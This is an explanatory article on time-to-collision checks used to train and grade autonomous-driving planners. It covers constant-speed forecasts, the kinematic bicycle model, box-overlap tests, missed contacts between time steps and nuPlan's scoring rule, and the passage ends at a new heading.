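# Time-to-collision checks based on constant-speed forecasts, and what they miss when used to judge autonomous driving planners

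## What time to collision measures and why planners are tested with it

Time to collision (TTC) is the time that would pass before two road users touched if both kept moving according to a stated forecast. Traffic engineers adopted it in the 1970s to find dangerous encounters on roads where crashes were too rare to study. Developers of automated cars now use it to train and grade driving software. They set a threshold, often around one second, and the software fails the check if its car's TTC with another road user falls below it. The forecast usually assumes that every road user keeps its present speed. This makes the check fast and easy to reproduce, but it limits what can be concluded from a pass, because people on real roads brake and turn.

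### The planner and the scene around it

Most automated cars divide the work of driving between several programs. Perception software detects the objects around the car, prediction software estimates where they will go, and the planner sets the car's own path and speed. In *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), the planner returns a trajectory, which is a list of future positions and headings with a time attached to each. A separate controller then calculates the steering and acceleration needed to follow it. Other planners, such as the neural network trained in *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), output steering and acceleration directly.

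The automated car under test is called the ego vehicle, and every other road user in the scene, such as a lorry, cyclist or pedestrian, is called an actor. Simulators usually approximate the shape of each road user with a bounding box, a rectangle seen from above and turned to match the road user's heading. They treat two road users as touching when their boxes overlap. Five numbers define a bounding box: the two coordinates of its centre, its heading, its length and its width.

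### Too few crashes to count

It is hard to judge a planner by counting its crashes, because competent drivers crash very rarely. Drivers in the United States had about 1.3 crashes per million vehicle-kilometres in 2018, according to *PRISMA* (de Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues, 2023). An ego vehicle that averages 10 metres per second covers 150 metres in a fifteen-second simulation, so a planner that crashed as often as those drivers would crash once in roughly five million simulations.

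Deaths are rarer still, at 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles in the US in the first half of 2026, according to the federal estimate Potter cites in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimated that automated cars would have to travel between hundreds of millions and hundreds of billions of miles on real roads to prove their reliability by counts of deaths and injuries. The test fleets of the time would have needed decades or centuries to cover those distances.

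Planners crash more often than that in simulation, partly because researchers pick difficult scenes for them, but the best ones still have few crashes to compare. When Jaeger and colleagues ran PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, on a standard set of nuPlan simulations, it scored 98.1 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions and 93.3 for TTC. It lost more than three times as many points on TTC as on collisions, so TTC gives evaluators more failures to compare. Two planners also get the same crash count if one misses a cyclist by ten centimetres and the other by two metres.

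Road-safety researchers had the same difficulty long before automated cars. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong note in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions* that even at a busy urban intersection, it may take several years of observation to estimate the crash rate with acceptable precision. Researchers therefore looked for a more frequent event that is related to crashes. A surrogate safety measure is a number, computed from how road users move, that indicates the risk of a crash without waiting for one. Researchers set a threshold on this number to identify traffic conflicts, which an international association of conflict researchers agreed to define as situations where two or more road users approach each other so closely in space and time that there is "a risk of collision if their movements remain unchanged".

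General Motors popularised the study of traffic conflicts, or close calls, in 1968, according to *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022), a review of danger measures for automated cars. The case for studying conflicts rests on the premise that they and crashes have related failure mechanisms, as *HERMES* (2026) states for intersections. If that holds, one can picture traffic events as a pyramid with fatal crashes at the tip, lesser crashes below them and conflicts at the broad base. In 1982, Ezra Hauer expressed the expected number of crashes as the number of conflicts multiplied by the share that end in a crash.

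Swedish work at urban intersections, cited by Davis and colleagues, put that share at about one crash per 100,000 serious conflicts. The share is hard to estimate. Some early studies found more crashes where there were more conflicts, while others found no relation or fewer crashes. One plausible reason is that mild and severe conflicts have different chances of ending in a crash, so a count that mixes them has no stable ratio to crashes. Researchers therefore needed a way to grade the severity of conflicts, and TTC became the best-known one.

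### Hayward's measure

John Hayward, then at Pennsylvania State University, wanted an objective way to detect near misses. In *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger* (1972), he proposed a scale that measured danger by the time remaining until two vehicles would collide "if the collision course and speed difference are maintained", as quoted in *Issues in Developing and Applying Crash-Conflict Models* (Rajeswaran, Persaud and Jafari Anarkooli, 2022).

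TTC is the time until a collision that would happen if neither road user changed speed or direction, but in nearly every encounter somebody brakes or swerves and avoids it. TTC falls as the two road users approach each other, reaches a minimum, and rises again once one of them acts. Hayward used that minimum to measure how close the encounter came to a crash. Swedish researchers preferred the value when a road user began to brake or swerve, and counted a conflict as serious if that value was under 1.5 seconds.

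The simplest case is one car following another in the same lane. Write $d$ for the gap from the front bumper of the follower to the rear bumper of the leader, $v_F$ for the follower's speed and $v_L$ for the leader's. Then

$$
\mathrm{TTC} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{d}{v_F - v_L} & \text{if } v_F > v_L,\\[2ex] \infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

The difference $v_F - v_L$ is the closing speed. If it is zero or negative, the gap is not shrinking, so no collision occurs under the forecast and TTC is infinite. Very small closing speeds cause problems in practice. *hia-gat* (2026), a study of freeway conflicts, excludes any pair closing at less than half a foot per second.

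Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and the car ahead at 10, with 12 metres between them. The closing speed is 5 metres per second, so TTC is 12 / 5 = 2.4 seconds. If neither changes speed, after 1.6 seconds the gap will be 4 metres and TTC will be 0.8 seconds, which fails a one-second threshold. If the car ahead then speeds up to 15 metres per second, TTC becomes infinite, although the cars are still 4 metres apart.

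Whether 2.4 seconds counts as dangerous depends on the threshold. *Time To Collision (TTC)*, an entry in an online catalogue of such measures, lists thresholds of 1, 1.5 and 3 seconds from published studies. The encounter above counts as a conflict only under the 3-second threshold.

TTC is one of many surrogate safety measures. Researchers often use it alongside post-encroachment time, which is the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. Post-encroachment time requires no forecast because an observer times what happened, but it cannot be measured until both have passed. TTC can be calculated at every instant from positions and speeds alone, which suits software that grades a drive step by step.

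### The general definition and its forecast

Cars that cross at a junction have no single gap to divide by a closing speed. The general definition replaces the gap with the distance between two outlines and looks for the first moment at which that distance reaches zero. The catalogue entry writes it for two actors $A_1$ and $A_2$ at the present time $t$ as

$$
\mathrm{TTC}(A_1, A_2, t) = \min\big(\{\tau \ge 0 : d(p_1(t+\tau),\, p_2(t+\tau)) = 0\} \cup \{\infty\}\big).
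$$

Here $p_1(t+\tau)$ and $p_2(t+\tau)$ are the forecast positions of the two road users $\tau$ seconds from now, and $d$ is the distance between them. The time to collision is the smallest $\tau$ at which the two touch in the forecast. If they never touch, it is infinite. For two cars in one lane at constant speeds, the expression reduces to the gap divided by the closing speed.

TTC depends heavily on how the forecast represents the size of road users. Westhofen and colleagues point out that treating each vehicle as a single point gives an infinite TTC in many intersection scenes. Even if two paths cross, the points hardly ever reach the crossing at exactly the same time. Bounding boxes take up space, so contact between them is much easier to detect.

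TTC depends on the motion model used to forecast $p_1$ and $p_2$, which the definition does not specify. Two analysts can therefore apply the definition correctly to the same scene and get different values. In the earlier example, the two cars are 12 metres apart and closing at 5 metres per second. If one analyst assumes that both speeds stay constant, TTC is 2.4 seconds. If the other sees the brake lights of the car ahead and forecasts that it will keep slowing by 2 metres per second every second, the cars touch when $5\tau + \tau^2 = 12$, which gives about 1.8 seconds.

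Time to collision can vary greatly depending on how it is calculated. *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (Li, Anis and colleagues, 2023) compared the conventional one-dimensional calculation with one that follows vehicles in three dimensions. The one-dimensional result could be off by 300 per cent above 1.5 seconds, while the error below 1.5 seconds was about 20 per cent. A one-second threshold falls in the more accurate range, but a 20 per cent error is still enough to turn a narrow pass into a fail.

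Two forecasts recur in tests of planners. A constant-velocity forecast fixes both speed and direction, so every road user travels in a straight line. A constant-speed forecast fixes the speed but may let the path bend, as when Jaeger and colleagues move each actor with a kinematic bicycle model, a simple description of a steered vehicle. The two forecasts agree on a straight road but put a turning car in different places, so a conflict that appears under one may be absent under the other. *HERMES* notes that road users at urban intersections often break the assumption of constant speed and direction because so many of them are turning, yielding or braking. Westhofen and colleagues point out that researchers designed TTC and related measures to study human drivers, and they advise great care in applying them to automated ones.

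### CARLA, nuPlan and NAVSIM

Evaluators can test a planner in open loop or closed loop. In open-loop testing, the ego vehicle follows a recorded human drive whatever the planner proposes, and the evaluator measures how far the proposal strays from what the human did. In closed-loop testing, the planner's output moves the ego vehicle, and the simulator gives the planner the new scene for its next decision, many times a second. Small mistakes can build up, as they would on a road, and the ego vehicle can end up in places where the human driver never was.

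The other cars in a simulation can be non-reactive or reactive. Non-reactive cars repeat their recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle does, so a car that safely followed the human driver in the recording may rear-end the ego vehicle if the planner brakes earlier than the human did. Reactive cars usually follow a simple car-following rule that slows each car as it nears the one ahead.

CARLA is a synthetic three-dimensional world of towns and traffic in which planners drive closed-loop. Jaeger and colleagues used 36 routes, each 1 to 2 km long with 5 to 21 staged emergencies. Background traffic reaches 80 km/h. CARLA can produce dangers that rarely appear in recordings, but Karnchanachari and colleagues object that its maps and its road users' behaviour lack realism. Some of the staged actors are also non-reactive. One typical failure Jaeger and colleagues describe is a car that runs a red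 light at speed and hits the ego vehicle from behind.

nuPlan starts from real traffic. Its makers recorded 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, and each simulation picks up one of these drives and hands the ego vehicle to the planner, normally for 15 seconds with ten decisions per second. It offers both kinds of traffic. In the reactive version cars keep to the centre of their lane and follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula. Pedestrians and cyclists replay their recordings in both versions, because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged their behaviour too uncooperative to model well.

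The choice of simulated traffic can change the TTC score substantially even when the driving is identical. Jaeger and colleagues made the ego vehicle retrace the human driver's recorded path exactly. These drives scored 96.8 out of 100 for TTC in non-reactive traffic but only 80.8 in reactive traffic, and their score for avoiding collisions fell from 99.8 to 85.6. The human had been responding to the real cars, and the reactive simulated cars behaved differently.

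NAVSIM falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The planner receives real sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive and outputs a single four-second trajectory, which it cannot revise. The simulator moves the ego vehicle along that trajectory while all the other actors move as they did in the recording, then scores the outcome. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, explains that it avoids closed-loop testing because a camera-based planner would need realistic new images for every position the car might reach, and simulators could not yet produce them well enough.

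NAVSIM also excludes easy scenes. On the unfiltered recordings, a car that held its speed and heading earned 79 per cent of the combined score, against 91 per cent for the human drivers. Removing the scenes where this was good enough, along with some faulty recordings, cut the car's score to 22 per cent. Because it tests only a single decision per scene, NAVSIM cannot show how a planner recovers from its own errors or how other road users would respond to the planner, so the *NAVSIM* paper recommends CARLA as a complement. Researchers still rely heavily on NAVSIM. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) grades planners with the benchmark's second version, in which TTC is one of nine measures.

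## Computing the check step by step

Jaeger and colleagues trained their planner, CaRL, with a simple TTC check. The check starts from the current position, heading and speed of the ego vehicle and every other actor. It then uses a kinematic bicycle model to project them all forward at constant speed for one second, in five steps of 200 milliseconds. If the ego vehicle's bounding box overlaps another actor's at any step, the check fails and CaRL earns less reward.

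The forecast treats the ego vehicle like every other actor. CaRL outputs only its next steering and acceleration command, so it has no planned path for the check to follow. Other planners allow a more specific test. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner for CARLA, first proposes a target speed. It then simulates the ego vehicle driving towards that speed and compares the result with a two-second forecast of the other actors (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024, *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*). If the boxes overlap, it sets the target speed to zero.

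A simpler program could skip the forecast and look for obstacles in a fixed area in front of the car. *Expert Drivers for Autonomous Driving* (Jaeger, 2021), a master's thesis on rule-based driving in CARLA, shows how this fails when a cyclist crosses the car's path. While the cyclist is approaching from the side, the area ahead is empty, so the car drives on even though the two are about to collide. Once the cyclist is in front, the car waits even though the cyclist will be gone before the car arrives. Forecasting the positions of both corrects both mistakes, if the forecast is roughly right.

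### The kinematic bicycle model

The kinematic bicycle model merges a car's two front wheels into one and its two rear wheels into one, and assumes flat ground. Only the front wheel steers. The model is called kinematic because it leaves out forces. It assumes that neither wheel slides sideways, so each moves in the direction it points.

The model describes a vehicle at any moment with these quantities:

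- $x$ and $y$, the position of the vehicle's centre, in metres
- $\psi$, its heading, the direction in which the body points
- $v$, its speed, and $a$, its acceleration
- $\delta$, the angle of the front wheel relative to the body
- $l_f$ and $l_r$, the distances from the centre to the front and rear axles, which add up to the wheelbase
- $\beta$, the slip angle, which is the angle between the direction in which the body points and the direction in which its centre moves.

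The slip angle exists because a turning car does not travel exactly where its nose points. The rear wheel follows the body and the front wheel pulls to one side, so the centre moves in a direction between the two:

$$
\beta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{l_r}{l_f + l_r}\tan\delta\right).
$$

The other equations give the rate at which each quantity changes, written with a dot:

$$
\dot{x} = v\cos(\psi+\beta), \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin(\psi+\beta), \qquad \dot{\psi} = \frac{v}{l_r}\sin\beta, \qquad \dot{v} = a.
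$$

The first two equations split the speed into $x$ and $y$ parts. The third gives the turning rate, which grows with speed and steering angle and shrinks as the vehicle gets longer. A constant-speed forecast sets $a = 0$. If the steering angle also stays fixed, the centre travels round a circle of radius $R = l_r / \sin\beta$. For ordinary steering angles, $R$ is close to the wheelbase divided by $\tan\delta$.

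A computer follows these equations in small jumps. Jaeger's thesis gives the usual update, which multiplies each rate by the length of the time step $\Delta t$ and adds the result to the old value. For a constant-speed forecast, the update from step $k$ to step $k+1$ is

$$
\begin{aligned}
x_{k+1} &= x_k + v\cos(\psi_k+\beta)\,\Delta t,\\
y_{k+1} &= y_k + v\sin(\psi_k+\beta)\,\Delta t,\\
\psi_{k+1} &= \psi_k + \frac{v}{l_r}\sin\beta\,\Delta t,\\
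v_{k+1} &= v_k.
\end{aligned}
$$

The output of one step becomes the input of the next, and five steps of 0.2 seconds cover the whole second.

The model needs values for $l_f$ and $l_r$. Farama Foundation's *Kinematics*, the documentation of a highway-driving simulator, places the centre midway between the axles, so the fraction in the slip-angle formula is one half. *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021) instead fits the model to CARLA, adjusting the axle distances and the conversion from driving commands to wheel angle and acceleration until the predicted positions and headings match those recorded from a simulated car.

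A real car deviates from the model when it corners hard, because its tyres slide a little. In *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models*, Aertssen, van Alen and colleagues (2026) drove an instrumented Nissan Leaf through figure-eights, U-turns and a roundabout, and compared its measured path with the predictions of three bicycle models. In corners, the kinematic model's position errors were about three times those of the two models that include tyre forces. These errors were averaged over five-second predictions, whereas CaRL forecasts only one second ahead, so its errors have less time to grow. Aertssen and colleagues also cite earlier measurements by Kong and colleagues, in which the kinematic model did about as well over short horizons as one with simple tyre forces.

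In nuPlan, tyre slip does not affect the ego vehicle at all, because the simulator itself moves that vehicle with a kinematic bicycle model.

### Testing two rectangles for overlap

After each step, the check tests whether the ego vehicle's rectangle overlaps any other. A standard method is the separating-axis test, because the rectangles usually point in different directions and comparing their left, right, front and rear edges is not enough. If two rectangles do not overlap, a straight line parallel to a side of one of them fits between them. The test therefore needs to try only four directions, the length and width directions of each rectangle.

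The test takes one direction at a time and projects both rectangles onto a line in that direction, like shadows. If there is a gap between the shadows, the rectangles are apart and the test can stop. If the shadows overlap in all four directions, the rectangles overlap too.

Write $\mathbf{c}_A$ and $\mathbf{c}_B$ for the centres of boxes $A$ and $B$. Box $A$ has length $L_A$ and width $W_A$. The arrow $\mathbf{u}_A$, one metre long, points along its length, and $\mathbf{w}_A$, also one metre long, points across it. In a direction $\mathbf{n}$, half the length of the box's shadow is

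$$
r_A(\mathbf{n}) = \frac{L_A}{2}\,|\mathbf{u}_A\cdot\mathbf{n}| + \frac{W_A}{2}\,|\mathbf{w}_A\cdot\mathbf{n}|,
$$

where the dot stands for the product that measures how far one arrow extends along another. The same formula gives $r_B(\mathbf{n})$ for box $B$. The boxes are apart if, for any of the four directions,

$$
|(\mathbf{c}_B-\mathbf{c}_A)\cdot\mathbf{n}| > r_A(\mathbf{n}) + r_B(\mathbf{n}).
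$$

Take two cars, each 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide. The second car's centre is 3.5 metres ahead of the first's and 3.1 metres to the left, and it points 45 degrees to the left. Along the first car's length, the centres are 3.5 metres apart and the half-shadows add up to 4.55 metres, so the shadows overlap. They also overlap across its width, where the centres are 3.1 metres apart and the half-shadows add up to 3.30. A program that tried only these two directions would report a crash. Along the second car's length, however, the centres are 4.67 metres apart and the half-shadows add up to only 4.55, which leaves a gap of 12 centimetres between the cars.

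### The procedure and a straight approach

The whole check fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
function TTC_check(ego, actors):
    copy the present state of ego and of every actor
    for k = 1 to 5:
        for each road user, including ego:
            advance it 0.2 s with the bicycle model,
            keeping its speed constant
        for each actor:
            if its box overlaps the ego box:
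                return FAIL, first overlap at 0.2 * k seconds
    return PASS
```

The loop begins at 0.2 seconds because an overlap at time zero is already a collision, which the simulator detects separately. The check compares each actor only with the ego vehicle, so a forecast crash between two other cars does not count.

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) straight towards a stopped car, covering 2 metres in each interval. The table shows the gap between the bumpers for two starting distances. A negative number means the boxes overlap.

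| Forecast time | Gap if it starts at 9 m | Gap if it starts at 10.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 7 m | 8.5 m |
| 0.4 s | 5 m | 6.5 m |
| 0.6 s | 3 m | 4.5 m |
| 0.8 s | 1 m | 2.5 m |
| 1.0 s | −1 m | 0.5 m |

From 9 metres, the true TTC is 9 / 10 = 0.9 seconds. The check tests no moment between 0.8 and 1.0 seconds, so it first finds the overlap at 1.0, which overstates the TTC by a tenth of a second. This error doesn't change the verdict, because the last test falls exactly on the one-second threshold. From 10.5 metres, the true TTC is 1.05 seconds, and the check passes because a gap of half a metre remains at the last test.

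On a straight approach, the ego vehicle fails the check if the gap to the car ahead is shorter than the distance the ego vehicle gains on it in one second. If the ego vehicle drives at 10 metres per second towards a stopped car, the limit is 10 metres. If the car ahead is moving at 8 metres per second, the limit is 2 metres.

The rule also applies to vehicles behind the ego vehicle. If a car follows 4 metres behind and is 5 metres per second faster, the boxes overlap after 0.8 seconds and the ego vehicle fails the check. *TransFuser* (2022) describes an earlier CARLA planner that avoided this, a rule-based expert that generated training examples for a neural network. The expert used only the front half of the ego vehicle's box so that forecast rear-end collisions would not count. Jaeger and colleagues mention no such exception for CaRL.

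### What to assume about steering

The bicycle model needs a steering angle for every vehicle, and the term "constant speed" does not specify one. Jaeger and colleagues do not state in their paper which angle they used, but the code they promised to publish has to contain that choice.

One option is to set every steering angle to zero. Then $\beta = 0$, the heading never changes, and the bicycle model reduces to

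$$
x(t) = x_0 + v\,t\cos\psi_0, \qquad y(t) = y_0 + v\,t\sin\psi_0.
$$

This is the constant-velocity forecast. The axle distances have dropped out of the equations, so the bicycle model adds nothing.

The other option, used in related planners, is to keep each vehicle's current steering angle for the whole second, so that a turning car continues along its arc. Jaeger's thesis calls this the "action repeat assumption", because each car repeats its current steering, throttle and brake at every future step. The exception is the ego vehicle, whose brake is set to zero. The forecast is used to decide whether the ego vehicle needs to brake, so it has to show what happens without braking.

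*DriveLM* (2023) explains that PDM-Lite repeats the other actors' controls because their future paths and controls are unknown, so the planner assumes they will stay similar. The Farama Foundation's highway simulator also predicts vehicles with constant steering by default. Constant steering is therefore the likelier reading of CaRL's check, though the evidence is indirect.

Repeating all of a car's controls can give a different forecast from holding its speed constant. A car that travels at 10 metres per second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared covers 7 metres in the next second if it keeps braking, but CaRL's constant-speed forecast moves it 10 metres. If the ego vehicle is close behind, the 3-metre difference can decide whether the check fails.

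The steering angle is also harder to obtain for some actors than for others. CARLA can report the controls of its simulated cars, but nuPlan's recordings show only how other cars moved, not how far their drivers turned the wheel. A programmer can estimate the angle from the turning rate $\dot{\psi}$ by running the model backwards:

$$
\sin\beta = \frac{l_r\,\dot{\psi}}{v}, \qquad \tan\delta = \frac{l_f+l_r}{l_r}\tan\beta.
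$$

The estimate is poor at very low speeds, where a small error in the recorded heading turns into a large steering angle.

The choice matters much more when the car is turning. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 10 metres per second with its front wheel turned 8 degrees to the left. Its wheelbase is 2.9 metres, and its centre is midway between the axles. The tangent of the slip angle is half the tangent of 8 degrees, or 0.070, so the slip angle is about 4 degrees. The radius is $1.45/\sin 4.0^\circ$, or about 20.7 metres, roughly that of a turn at a city junction.

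In one second the car covers 10 metres of this circle and turns through $10/20.7 = 0.48$ radians, or about 28 degrees. Its distance to the side of a straight line in its original direction of travel is

$$
R\,(1-\cos 0.48) \approx 2.4\ \text{m}.
$$

That is more than the width of a car. If the stopped car from the earlier example is again 9 metres straight ahead, the ego vehicle hits it on the straight-line forecast and the check fails. On the curved forecast, the ego vehicle passes beside it and the check succeeds. The straight-line forecast can also miss a collision, because a car waiting in the side road may be on the arc but well away from the straight line.

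*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) describes the same problem in a CARLA expert that kept its distance using a box fixed straight in front of the car. At higher speeds the box had to be so long that it extended into the opposing lane during turns and caused needless braking. The remedy was to predict the car's future positions with the bicycle model.

For gentle turns, the sideways difference is close to $v^2T^2/(2R)$, where $T$ is the length of the forecast, so it grows with the square of the speed. Jaeger judged that repeating the current controls caused few problems in practice, but the planner in that thesis drove at only 4 metres per second, and 3 at junctions. At 4 metres per second, the same steering angle puts the car 0.4 metres to the side after one second. CaRL drives among CARLA traffic that reaches 22 metres per second.

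The update rule also introduces an error in turns, because it holds the car's direction fixed during each step and changes it only at the end. This makes the start of the forecast curve too straight. With steps of 0.2 seconds, the forecast puts the car in the example 1.9 metres to the side instead of 2.4. With steps of 0.05 seconds, it puts the car 2.25 metres to the side. A programmer can remove most of this error by moving the vehicles in the shorter steps and testing for overlap only at every fourth one.

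The example is also near the limit of the kinematic model. The sideways acceleration in the turn is $v^2/R$, or 4.8 metres per second squared. According to *Numerically Stable Dynamic Bicycle Model for Discrete-time Control* (2020), earlier research found that the model's error becomes very large above $0.5\,\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. This limit is about 4.9 metres per second squared on dry asphalt, where $\mu$ is close to 1, but only about 2.5 on a wet road with half the friction, where a real car would run wide of the forecast arc.

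### Pedestrians

Jaeger and colleagues write that they forecast all actors, including pedestrians, with the bicycle model. The model uses a wheelbase and a steering angle, which pedestrians don't have. It also doesn't allow for stopping within a step, turning on the spot or walking sideways, all of which people can do.

The model does little harm if the pedestrian's steering angle is zero, because the forecast is then a straight walk at the present speed. With any other angle, the programmer has to invent a wheelbase, and a short one bends the path sharply. At 8 degrees of steering, a wheelbase of 0.3 metres gives a circle about 2 metres in radius. A slight wobble in the recorded heading could then make the forecast path curve back to the pavement when the pedestrian is actually walking straight across the road.

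Some earlier CARLA planners used a separate model for pedestrians. The experts in *TransFuser* and in Jaeger's thesis treat a pedestrian as a point with a velocity and an acceleration. Jaeger found this precise enough because CARLA's test pedestrians only run straight across the street. nuPlan's recorded pedestrians are less predictable, and Jaeger and colleagues report that CaRL still had particular difficulty avoiding them. They suspect the cause is the pedestrians' small size and flexible movement.

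A wrong forecast is off by fewer metres for a pedestrian than for a car, because people move more slowly. Someone who walks at 1.4 metres per second and stops at the kerb is 1.4 metres from the forecast position after one second. If the same person turns through a right angle and keeps walking, the error is 2 metres. Either error is still enough to move a person into or out of the ego vehicle's path. The *Time To Collision (TTC)* catalogue entry rates the measure as optimal for road vehicles but sub-optimal for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

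### Crashes that fall between two steps

The check tests only five separate moments. If two boxes meet and separate between tests, the check passes even though the forecast contains a crash. This can happen because the forecast doesn't stop boxes when they touch, so they pass through each other and keep moving.

This cannot happen on the straight approach to the stopped car. At 10 metres per second, the ego vehicle's box takes 0.9 seconds to pass through another 4.5-metre car, so several tests would detect the overlap if the forecast ran that long. Crossing traffic overlaps for less time.

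In this example, the ego vehicle stands still across a road and another car drives at right angles into its side. The ego vehicle is 2 metres wide and the other car is 4.5 metres long. The overlap begins when the other car's front reaches the near side of the ego vehicle and ends when its rear passes the far side. Between those moments, the other car travels 4.5 + 2 = 6.5 metres.

A test is certain to catch the overlap only if the car moves no more than 6.5 metres between tests. With a step of 0.3 seconds, this holds up to 6.5 / 0.3, or about 22 metres per second (78 km/h). With CaRL's step of 0.2 seconds, it holds up to about 32 metres per second (117 km/h). Above that speed, whether the check finds the crash depends on where the car happens to be when the forecast begins. If all starting positions are equally likely, the share of crashes that a single check skips is

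$$
1 - \frac{\ell}{v\,\Delta t},
$$

where $\ell$ is the distance over which the boxes overlap. At 30 metres per second, a 0.3-second step moves the car 9 metres, so the check skips 28 per cent of these crashes. A 0.2-second step moves it 6 metres and skips none.

City traffic rarely reaches 32 metres per second, but grazing contacts can be brief at any speed. Suppose both cars drive at 10 metres per second on paths that cross at right angles. Each is 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide, so each takes 0.65 seconds to clear the other's path. Their boxes overlap only while both cars are in the crossing. The overlap lasts the full 0.65 seconds if they arrive together, but may last only a few hundredths of a second if one arrives just as the other is leaving.

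Suppose the ego vehicle enters the crossing after 0.10 seconds and clears it after 0.75, while the other car enters after 0.65. The boxes overlap from 0.65 to 0.75 seconds. The check tests 0.6 seconds, when the other car has not arrived, and 0.8 seconds, when the ego vehicle has gone, so it finds no collision. On a real road, the front of the other car would hit the last metre of the ego vehicle's side at 36 km/h.

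Corners can also touch only briefly when two cars meet at an angle, because only a small triangle of one box enters the other. A check every 0.2 seconds can miss any contact shorter than that, whatever the cars' speed.

Repeating the check catches many of these contacts. During CaRL's training, the simulator advances 0.1 seconds at a time and runs a new check at each step. In the example, the next check begins 0.1 seconds later, so its third test falls 0.7 seconds after the first check began, in the middle of the overlap. As long as both cars keep moving as forecast, successive checks together test a moment every 0.1 seconds and can miss only contacts shorter than that. The simulator also has a separate collision test for crashes that actually happen. The crashes that still go undetected are mostly brief ones that somebody avoids at the last moment, which are the near misses TTC is meant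 to find.

A shorter step mostly solves this problem. Jaeger's thesis and *TransFuser* both used 50 milliseconds. At that step, the car that drives into the side of the stationary ego vehicle would have to exceed 130 metres per second to pass through undetected. The shorter step requires four times as many tests.

For straight-line forecasts, a programmer can compute TTC without time steps. The boxes move at constant speed and do not rotate, so the distance between their centres changes at a steady rate along each of the four directions of the separating-axis test. Simple algebra gives the period during which their projections overlap in each direction. The boxes touch at the first moment common to all four periods, which is the exact TTC. The method fails for turning cars because their boxes rotate.

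### Computing cost

A single check takes little computation. For nuPlan training, Jaeger and colleagues keep at most 50 vehicles, 50 pedestrians, 10 bicycles and 10 static objects, choosing those closest to the recorded human driver. If a scene reaches all four limits, the check moves the ego vehicle and the 120 others forward five times, and each time tests the ego vehicle's box for overlap with each of the others. These 600 overlap tests take some tens of thousands of additions and multiplications. With efficient code, a modern processor can do this in a small fraction of a millisecond.

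Most of the 600 tests are also unnecessary. The corner of a 4.5-by-2-metre box is about 2.5 metres from its centre, so two such cars cannot touch if their centres are more than 5 metres apart. Checking this distance first rules out nearly every actor without the full test.

The amount of computation matters because CaRL learns by trial and error. Jaeger and colleagues trained it on 300 million samples in CARLA and 500 million in nuPlan, where each sample is one step of simulated driving. At 600 overlap tests per sample, the nuPlan training could involve up to 300 billion tests, or 1.2 trillion if the check used 50-millisecond steps.

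The planner drives much better when it is trained on more samples. CaRL's driving score in CARLA rose from 31 to 64 out of 100 when Jaeger and colleagues went from 10 million to 300 million samples and used larger training batches. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with every infraction. They argue that code efficiency therefore directly affects planner quality, since slower code means fewer samples in the same time.

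The CARLA training took one week on 108 processor cores and eight graphics processors. Across 300 million samples, each extra millisecond per sample adds 83 hours of processor time. If all the cores share the work equally, that lengthens the training by about 45 minutes. A box-overlap check taking a tenth of a millisecond per sample would then add less than five minutes, and a more elaborate forecast taking 50 milliseconds would add about 39 hours.

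The constant-speed check therefore takes little time compared with the rest of the training. Jaeger and colleagues attribute delays in nuPlan to drawing the planner's input images and simulating reactive traffic. In CARLA, they report that frequent simulator crashes roughly doubled the training time. They could have used a finer time step without adding much training time, but running a slow prediction network at every sample would have taken up a noticeable part of the week.

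## How nuPlan and NAVSIM define the check

CaRL's check runs while the planner is still driving, so it has to forecast where all road users will go. nuPlan and NAVSIM grade a drive after the simulation has ended, when the software already has every road user's position at every moment. nuPlan still uses a forecast instead of those later positions. NAVSIM forecasts only the ego vehicle and looks up where the other road users went, so the same driving can pass one benchmark's check and fail the other's.

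### nuPlan's rule

The nuPlan documentation (2023) bases TTC on a constant-velocity forecast, which moves even a turning car in a straight line. The scorer checks the drive ten times per second. At each check, it moves the boxes of the ego vehicle and the other actors forward in steps of 0.1 seconds, up to 3 seconds. TTC is the time until the ego vehicle's box first overlaps another, or infinite if there is no overlap. The drive passes if the smallest TTC is above 0.95 seconds, so a single failure among the 150 or so checks in a fifteen-second drive fails the whole drive.

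The scorer tests only multiples of 0.1 seconds, so the 0.95-second threshold fails a first overlap at 0.9 seconds and passes one at 1.0 seconds. A threshold of 0.91 or 0.99 would give the same results. nuPlan does not explain why it uses 0.95, but the choice avoids a rounding problem. A computer that adds 0.1 ten times gets slightly less than 1, so a threshold of exactly one second could turn a pass into a fail.

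The table shows the effect for an ego vehicle that approaches a stopped car at 10 metres per second, judged at a single moment.

| Gap | Exact TTC | First overlap in nuPlan | nuPlan | CaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 m | 0.85 s | 0.9 s | fail | fail |
| 9.2 m | 0.92 s | 1.0 s | pass | fail |
| 9.8 m | 0.98 s | 1.0 s | pass | fail |
| 10.5 m | 1.05 s | 1.1 s | pass | pass |

At 9.2 metres, the exact TTC is below the stated threshold, but the ego vehicle still passes the check. nuPlan's effective limit on a straight approach is 0.9 seconds, which is 0.1 seconds more lenient than CaRL's.

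The other two seconds of the forecast have no effect on the score. nuPlan's results viewer uses them to draw a histogram of the smallest TTC in each drive, and counts anything longer than 3 seconds as 3. A developer can use the histogram to see that one planner often gets within 1.2 seconds of a collision while another rarely gets within 2.5, even though both receive full marks for TTC.

### Which actors count

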